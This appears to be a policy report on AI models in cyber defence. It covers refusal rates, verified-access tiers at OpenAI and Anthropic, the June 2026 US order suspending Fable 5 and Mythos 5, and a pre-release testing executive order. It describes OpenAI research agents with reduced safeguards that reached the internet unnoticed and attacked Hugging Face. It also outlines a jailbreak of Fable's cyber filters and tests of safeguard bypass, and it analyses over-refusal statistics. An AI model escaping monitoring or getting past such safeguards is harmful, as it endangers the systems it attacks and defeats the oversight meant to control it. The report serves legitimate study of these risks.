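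The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The paper calls this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. However, the overall refusal rate implies that only about 5% of requests contained such words, and that about seven in eight refusals were for requests without them. If the models had refused both groups at the lower rate, total refusals would have fallen by less than a tenth.

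Cisco Talos calls the burden that model refusals place on defenders a "safety penalty". When a model refuses to take apart a malicious program, the analyst has to do it by hand, and in a live incident the attacker keeps working in the meantime. Attackers can avoid the penalty by downloading GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which have far fewer restrictions. Talos argues that the penalty used to be worth accepting in exchange for much better models, but that open models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. It gives no refusal rate of its own and advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse.

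This is a good reason to let defenders bypass the safeguards, but a weaker reason to remove them for everyone. Open models still trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by several months, so attackers who have to use open models are at a disadvantage that removing the safeguards would eliminate. Hugging Face's experience suggests that a defender reading logs may not need the most capable model.

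### Keeping the evidence in-house

Hugging Face preferred to use its own machines partly because of the refusals and partly because the logs referred to stolen credentials. Anyone who obtained a working password or access key from the logs could have used it. With GLM-5.2, none of this material had to leave the company. Anything staff had already sent to the commercial models was presumably outside the company's control.

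An outside provider is one more organisation that could leak the evidence, and its staff may be able to read it. The risk is greatest early in an investigation, before the victim has replaced all the stolen credentials. A hospital's logs may identify patients, and a government's may reveal how its network is built. An AI developer may also be sending its evidence to a competitor.

Talos describes four ways for a security team to avoid depending on a provider's safeguards:

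- **Its own machines.** The team controls the model and the data, but suitable processors are expensive and can take months to obtain, and few teams have the specialists to run them.
- **A managed host.** The team chooses the model and a cloud company runs it without adding its own refusals. Dedicated machines are often scarce, while shared ones can bring back the same filters and worries about data.
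- **An automatic fallback.** Software sends each request to a closed model first and passes the refused ones to a smaller model that the team controls. The team then has two systems to maintain, and the models may understand the same request differently.
- **A shared model.** An industry pays for a common model and governs it together. Members would have to agree on the rules, and might all need it at once during an attack on their sector.

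The fallback handles refusals cheaply, but it doesn't keep requests secret, because each one goes to the closed model first. A team would have to send sensitive logs directly to its own model.

Defenders who run an open model also take on work that a provider would otherwise do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count incident response among the benefits of open weights, but point out that a fix reaches users only if they install it. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, helped to write the framework, so the framework's favourable account of open weights is not independent. TheCUBE Research adds that Hugging Face's attackers got in through a malicious dataset, and controlling a model's weights does not prevent that kind of attack. The author's warning is more persuasive than his enthusiasm for such systems, because he sells help with building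 them.

### OpenAI's tiers and the limits on Astra

OpenAI's verified access began as a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels: the default version, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised attacks on a customer's systems. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests rather than to be much better at hacking. It still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties. At first only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use it, according to The Decoder.

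The programme is now part of Daybreak, a suite of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking repairs. Daybreak Red adds advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. OpenAI decides separately for each model what a tier unlocks:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
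|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
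| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue approval therefore gets the same safeguards on GPT-6 Astra as any other customer. They can use GPT-6 Sol or Luna for work that Astra refuses. The restriction is consistent with how well both Astra models did in AISI's tests. OpenAI has said it is working to make GPT-6 Astra refuse less for customers with Blue approval, but it has not promised the same for GPT-6.2 Astra.

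Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI required existing users to meet the account-security rules by 1 October 2026. The key makes it harder for an attacker to take over an approved account, which is worth more to them than an ordinary one.

Organisations apply through a separate process and may have to describe their security work, their capabilities and the account they will use. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This is a reasonable way to ration a dangerous tool, but it favours organisations that already protect many others. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

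Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They cannot resell access or build it into products for customers. The standard safeguards apply until an administrator enables the looser ones for particular staff or projects. Even then, OpenAI may block, slow or redirect a request that looks risky or ambiguous. A user who thinks this is a mistake can send Support the exact message and a short description of the task.

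Users have few ways to contest a decision about access itself. Support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Individuals who switch off the required account security can lose their approval, and restoring the settings does not bring it back, so they have to verify their identity and apply again. OpenAI also removed some Blue users by mistake after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised but told them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of success.

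Such delays could be serious in an emergency. An individual who loses their security keys must wait 48 hours to recover the account, even with a saved recovery key. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days.

### Anthropic's tiers

At the time of the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Approval could have reduced Opus's refusals but would not have applied to Fable. Anthropic introduced three tiers in October. Help Net Security describes the lowest, Defense Access, as covering incident investigation, malware analysis and vulnerability checking, which is much of what Hugging Face needed.

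Applicants give Anthropic verification details, describe their work and attest that they have the security controls their tier requires. An attestation is quick, but its reliability depends on the applicant. Organisations with a business account can apply for any tier, while individual and small-team subscribers can get only Defense Access. A review for Red Team Access, which also covers authorised attacks, may take a few weeks, and qualifying organisations get Defense Access in the meantime.

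Anthropic measured the effect of the tiers with ten simulated attacks, each requiring several stages. It had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each of them five times:

- Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
- Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded.
- Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34.

The last figure, 68%, is practically the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat reports for the model with no safeguards. For attacks like these, Red Team approval gives users the model's full ability, so security depends on choosing the right users and noticing misuse. Some actions, such as deploying ransomware, remain blocked. The four successes under Defense Access also mean that a dishonest user with the easier approval could occasionally get past the safeguards.

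These tests measured attacks, so they don't show how often Defense Access would refuse to help a hospital with a real investigation. OpenAI's description of Daybreak gives no refusal rate for approved users either. Both companies could run requests from past incidents through each tier, with the victims' consent, and publish the share that the safeguards blocked. Customers could then compare the programmes before an emergency.

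Like OpenAI, Anthropic lets users contest individual blocks. In a letter that Fintable (2026) published, Anthropic tells a customer to report suspected mistakes through a form and promises that its staff will examine the block. This process can improve the safeguards over time, but it is not much help to someone who needs an answer the same night.

### The price of being monitored

Users of verified access give up some privacy in return for fewer refusals. Anthropic generally keeps approved users' data to look for misuse. In July, a customer whose agreement barred Anthropic from keeping any data had to create a separate workspace with data retention switched on. In October, the company promised to let eligible businesses store the data in a cloud they controlled, and made a temporary exception for organisations it had already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without retention.

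Daybreak approval does not include an agreement to delete data either. An organisation with such an agreement can use GPT-6 Cyber only after setting up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing, and it must send its requests from internet addresses on an approved list.

The companies have a good reason to keep records, because deleting everything immediately would make it hard to notice an approved user who slowly assembled an attack from harmless-looking requests. Verified access therefore addresses only half of Hugging Face's complaint. It can get a closed model to read the evidence, but the evidence still has to go to the provider. Storing the records in the customer's own cloud would reduce the risk of a later leak, though the model would still process the logs on someone else's machines.

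### Who can use these programmes

A large firm can meet most of the requirements. It has administrators to manage access, staff who can describe the work, and probably a department that already tests its own systems. It can apply for the higher tiers months before it needs them and keep an open model for its most sensitive evidence. Verified access mostly solves the problem of refusals for such a firm, but the provider can still change its rules or withdraw a model. OpenAI, for example, will remove one version of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer service in February 2027.

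A small hospital has a better chance of getting access than the early, invitation-only programmes suggest. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to critical infrastructure operators of any size, and its announcement mentions regional hospitals, according to NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*. Having staff who can use the access is harder. A hospital with two computer technicians is unlikely to apply before an attack, and even a review of a few days is too slow once an attack has begun.

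Such a hospital may do better to hire a security firm that already has approval. OpenAI lets approved firms work on systems they have explicit permission to analyse, but they cannot pass their access on to the hospital. The hospital could also buy a ready-made product. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it planned to put Mythos 5 into its partners' defence tools. In either case the hospital pays a company that depends on the developer's approval, and its patients' data may pass through both companies.

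Volunteer maintainers of open-source software can apply to both companies as individuals. They usually have permission to test their own code, so the limits on scope should cause little trouble. But OpenAI requires a paid plan and a security key, though volunteers may earn nothing from the work, and a maintainer who uses a pseudonym has to reveal their identity. Neither company's individual tier covers penetration tests, but this matters less to a maintainer who only wants to confirm and fix a reported flaw.

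Researchers abroad have the most to lose. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and it will not approve researchers in excluded countries however good their work is. Anthropic requires a record of reported flaws, which favours established researchers because newcomers may need the better tools to build that record. Researchers outside both programmes can still download an open-weight model, so proposals to ban Chinese open-weight models would hurt these researchers most if other countries copied the bans.

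Early preparation is important for all four. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the attack for security chiefs, said, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He is right about emergencies, because an approved account can fail for reasons its owner cannot fix in time. For everyday work, an exception may be enough, and it gives defenders a better model than they could run themselves. A team that can afford it should have both an exception and a tested model of its own.

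### An attack from inside a developer

As with the incident at AISI, screening customers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. The attacking agents had reduced safeguards, while Hugging Face had to work with models whose safeguards were fully on.

Better supervision inside OpenAI might have stopped the agents. In late May, a team there noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. OpenAI missed several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

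OpenAI afterwards isolated the model's weights, restricted internet access in its research systems and put more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning and actions. These measures restrict the developer's own use of its models, which verified access does not, but they rely on the developer to enforce them. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests and could only clean up its own systems and warn others.

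## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a government veto in practice

In April 2026 Anthropic decided by itself who could use Mythos Preview. Two months later the US government intervened in that decision for the model's successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off both models for every customer worldwide, three days after launching them. The department withdrew its restrictions after 18 days without publishing the evidence behind them.

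### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable had strong filters against cyber misuse and was meant for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards.

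This split let the company sell the model's general abilities widely while limiting access to its cyber skills. But it left only safeguards between the public product and the restricted one, so anyone who got past them might gain the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

Officials already worried about who those partners were. In early June Anthropic admitted SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, to Glasswing. The White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke this access, and it did so immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's*. SK Telecom had only seven employees in China, but its parent group has large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that officials considered export controls at that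 point and held off once SK Telecom had lost access.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release of Fable, and that nobody had objected. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the evening of 11 June about a report by its researchers, who had jailbroken Fable. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

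The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. He required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term covers organisations incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

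The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address or a bank card does not prove citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that an American company's account may also carry requests from foreign employees or from software that calls the model automatically. Even a check that wrongly admitted only one in a thousand foreign users would let through 100,000 out of every 100 million, and each could expose Anthropic to penalties.

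### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and on 26 June Lutnick wrote that these efforts had "yielded significant progress". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex to his letter, as well as to those organisations' foreign employees and its own. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that on 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn".

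| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved companies, and some government agencies |
| 30 June | The general public again, from 1 July | Approved US organisations only, although the licence requirement had ended |

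The letter of 26 June approved whole organisations, including their foreign staff, so Anthropic only had to know which organisation an account belonged to, not the user's nationality. If Commerce had started with a list of approved organisations, trusted partners might have kept access to Mythos 5 throughout.

If the department was concerned about a jailbreak of Fable, it is not obvious why it also restricted Mythos. Mythos users already had looser safeguards, so they had less need for a jailbreak. The department might have been worried about the partners, or it might have wanted to control the underlying model under both names.

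The government also kept some influence over Mythos after the legal restriction ended. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other American and international partners.

### How export law reached a hosted model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology with military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through regulations that cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He also cited a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being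 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power over emerging technology before.

BIS can put an item on a public control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that placed model weights there. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions and takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The department had never used one to cut off foreigners everywhere.

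The order applied inside the United States because of a rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if Anthropic gave an Indian engineer in San Francisco a controlled weights file, it would legally be exporting the file to India.

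### Points of law in dispute

Lawyers disagree about whether someone who uses a hosted model receives an export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that such a user probably does not. The user gets answers from the model but never sees its weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

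Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the government's authority plausible but sees the same difficulty. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. He takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

Commerce could reply that remote users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review compares this with reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so it is a reason to limit bulk use but a weak reason to stop a Canadian programmer from asking one question.

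Another theory is that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop an intrusion tool or another item covered by export law. That might justify requiring a licence for exploit code, but not for a contract summary. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole rather than particular answers.

The government's case is stronger when applied to staff who handle the weights, because giving someone the weights probably does count as a release. But barring these staff may do the most damage to security. Rozenshtein warns that a ban could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

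The breadth of the order is also open to challenge. It applied to citizens of every American ally, although the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Commerce might answer that a Chinese agency could use an account in Canada or France. Lutnick did refer to the risk of diversion, but he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available, though Fable would fit it less easily than open-weight models because Anthropic had never published Fable's weights.

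Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act sets out for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal sign-off from other departments. His answer describes how BIS normally handles such letters, but it does not settle whether the act's section on emerging technologies required more.

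The courts have not settled these questions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, which builds software for lawyers, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the 2018 act. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. If Commerce sends a similar letter about another model, the recipient will face the same uncertainty.

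### The suspected jailbreak

The fullest public account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when he refused. Another person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and of dismissing the problem as isolated.

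Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had seen revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic had warned at the launch that narrower ones were likely.

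Anthropic later repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code that exploited a flaw, and all eight models the company tested could do this too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic says that Amazon's technique got into what it calls the safety margin of Fable's filters without reaching the model's most dangerous skills. The filters block clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, but also many that are probably harmless, so that a small mistake by the filter will not let through anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin unusually wide for Fable.

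Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic had given her the report, so her opinion is useful but not fully independent. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken with technical staff involved and also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

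The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the results in the report were not dangerous in themselves, but it is weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have made Fable do. Officials who learned on a Thursday night that a simple request could get past Fable's filters could reasonably worry about what a skilled attacker would find within days. Testers could have settled this only by trying the technique on much harder tasks, such as building a complete attack, and checking whether Fable then did better than models already available.

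Part of the disagreement came from the lack of a common scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack and how easy they are to discover. Anthropic says Amazon's technique added almost no ability beyond existing tools, but it seems to have been easy to discover. A developer that looked mainly at added ability and an official who looked mainly at ease of discovery could reach opposite conclusions about the same report.

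### What the order could have prevented

The order could not keep the abilities described in Amazon's report from attackers, because other models that offered them stayed online, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. An administration official told Axios that the government left other models alone because they did not reach the level of Mythos. That reason would justify the order only if Amazon's technique, or a better one, could bring out abilities that only Mythos had.

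For 18 days, the shutdown kept attackers from finding and using such a jailbreak, if one existed, and prevented any attempts to distil the two models. Nobody can say whether either would have happened. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so the order would mainly have stopped people who had evaded those blocks. The order's terms would not have stopped American criminals from using Fable. They lost access only because Anthropic had to shut out everyone.

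The clearest security gain was a new filter that Anthropic worked with the government to train. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter made Fable harder to misuse, but attackers could still get similar results from other models. A request with a deadline might have achieved the same without a shutdown. Sacks says officials tried this and Anthropic refused, while Anthropic's source says the company got 90 minutes and no details. Both accounts could be true, because a company is unlikely to withdraw its main product over a threat nobody has described to it.

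The order showed that a government can quickly veto a closed model. One letter to Anthropic cut off Fable's users around the world in less than five hours. No government could do that to an open-weight model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's control over access to Fable was such a chokepoint, although it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans.

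### What the shutdown cost

Security professionals objected first, in an open letter that Stamos organised. It had nearly 150 signatories by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," Stamos said. The signatories feared that developers would avoid punishment by removing abilities that defenders rely on, while Chinese developers and hackers kept theirs.

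Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which partly confirms her prediction.

There is less evidence of harm from the interruption itself. Nobody has counted the flaws that went unrepaired because of it. The models had been available for only three days, so few teams can have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's other models were unaffected. Defenders mostly lost two to three weeks with a better tool, which is a noticeable part of a head start that may last only a few months.

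Legion is an American company that employs Canadian developers in Canada. In its lawsuit, it claimed that it had instantly lost the latest tool at the centre of its work and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A company asking a court for help has reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms, and Legion could still use Opus 4.8. Still, its complaint shows that a control on foreigners can hurt an American business.

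Other customers had to find every program that might call the suspended models, including those set to adopt the newest version automatically. Greenberg Traurig also advised them to check which foreign employees had access and to record when that access was cut off. Companies may have to repeat this work whenever a government restricts a model, and small companies are less likely to have staff who can do it.

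Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's newest models for two weeks, though many of them needed the models for their work. Lutnick restored their access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and to Fable 5 four days later. Rozenshtein argues that a lasting rule like this would make it very hard for American developers to attract foreign talent.

Allied governments found that they could lose a defensive tool overnight because of a dispute in Washington. Axios reports that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, though it does not name the countries or the work they had to stop. The first list of trusted organisations was limited to the United States, so foreign partners waited longest. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports concern among politicians around the world and stronger calls for "sovereign AI", models that a country controls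 itself. Duncan writes that the order had shaken trust in the reliability of American systems. It is too early to know how many foreign customers will change supplier because of the order, but those who do may well choose Chinese open-weight models, which American officials cannot switch off.

### Who gave reasons, and who could object

The public learned the terms of the order from leaks. Reuters saw Lutnick's letter on 15 June, and Bloomberg published it the next day. In it, he mentioned the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would get the models, but gave no facts about the jailbreak. Amazon declined to discuss its report.

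Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The department may still have thought the risk too great, or it may have acted before CAISI had studied the jailbreak. A published summary of the evaluation would show which, without having to reveal the technique.

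Anthropic could apply for a licence and argue its case in meetings. Its customers had no part in that process, and Legion's only recourse was an expensive lawsuit. On 18 June, the four House members sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what the evidence was, what the criteria were for lifting the restriction, who would decide, and whether other models had the same abilities. A developer would need those answers to know how to avoid a similar order.

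Lutnick also had the final say over the trusted organisations, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". An organisation that he left out could not look up the criteria or appeal the decision. Anthropic's selection for Glasswing had similar faults, but the company had at least described in general terms what it was looking for. Government approval could have made the choice more accountable, since officials answer to Congress and the courts, but keeping the letter and the list private did little to achieve this.

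Secrecy also made it hard to tell whether the government had treated Anthropic fairly. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Officials said they had singled out Mythos for its ability, but in AISI's tests in May, GPT-5.5 had done about as well as the earlier Mythos Preview. Amazon's warning was a separate and recent cause, so none of this proves retaliation. But if a government wants people to believe it acted for security reasons, it has to give those reasons to someone who can check them.

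The order has serious defenders. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case that a frontier model is the kind of technology export controls exist to govern. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. This approach suits a hosted model because its developer can restore access, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack. The argument justifies a pause of a few days better than the 18-day pause, during which Anthropic showed that much weaker models gave the same results.

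Just Security adds that Commerce may have had few alternatives to a private letter, because the administration had rejected broader safety rules for AI. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The two sides therefore disagreed more about how officials should use a veto than about whether one should exist. An emergency order could, for example, expire after a week unless the government showed its evidence to an independent reviewer. That would keep the speed that Loveless values and give developers a way to correct a mistake.

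### The conditions Anthropic accepted

In his letter of 26 June Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without explaining what this meant. Four days later the company published its own list of commitments:

- It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help.
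- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic promised quick warnings about jailbreaks, which could prevent another rushed decision like that of 12 June. It also promised early access, which gives officials time to object before customers depend on a model. The main drawback is that Anthropic made these promises while its most valuable products depended on the goodwill of the department it was promising to help. Some of the promises continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so outsiders cannot tell which ones Anthropic made because of the order.

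Other developers have also drawn lessons from the episode. One person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not dare to defy the White House. The president's executive order of 2 June asks developers to share new models with the government voluntarily. But according to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that BIS could restrict the models of a company that declined, and that the industry was now aware of this.

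## Government access before release: the 2026 executive order and what followed

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed a milder measure, Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to show the government their most capable cyber models before releasing them to outside partners. Officials cannot use the order to forbid a release, so, as written, it has developers give up some secrecy and perhaps some time but lets them keep the model and make the final decision about releasing it.

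### What the order asks for

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to prepare a test and a framework for using it.

The test is a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. Only cyber ability counts, so a model with dangerous skills in biology but none in hacking would not be covered.

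The framework is voluntary and offers developers three things:

- They can ask the government whether a model they are still developing is covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
- They can choose those partners together with the government.

The 30 days come before the first outside partners get the model, not before public release. In a programme like Glasswing, the government would get the model first, the chosen companies next and everyone else last, if at all. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days, and describes the change as a compromise between security officials and opponents of regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*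 mentions reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory.

The order names "the Federal Government" as the recipient, not a particular agency, and does not list what officials may do with a model. It requires "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk, intellectual property and use, but leaves their content to the framework. The order clearly allows testing, but it is less clear whether the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks, could use the model to find flaws for its own operations. If the NSA kept such flaws secret, other attackers could exploit them too.

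Other parts of the order are plainly defensive. One sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. This could speed up the slow repairs that limited Glasswing, and it takes no control away from developers. Another requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

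### What a developer gives up

A developer that takes part shares only one of the six powers of ownership, the choice of users, and only for the early period. It still holds, runs and modifies the weights, sets the safeguards and earns the income. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gets no authority to approve or block launches.

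The order does not define "access", and the developer's risk depends on what it means. If testers send requests to the developer's machines, the weights stay there, but giving testers a copy creates a second place from which the weights could be stolen. Testers can learn more from a copy, though a developer could also let them work on its own machines with the safeguards switched off.

Much of this cooperation predated the order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine new models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order added a classified threshold, gave the NSA the leading role and involved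 officials in choosing the first customers.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks that summer, while the agencies were still writing the framework. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) writes that officials in this period relied on pressure, without a legal basis, published criteria or fixed timelines. She places OpenAI's gated rollout in that period, along with the shutdown of Anthropic's models and the approval of a limited set of organisations under unpublished criteria. It is therefore hard to tell how far OpenAI chose its first users itself and how far it accepted the government's choices.

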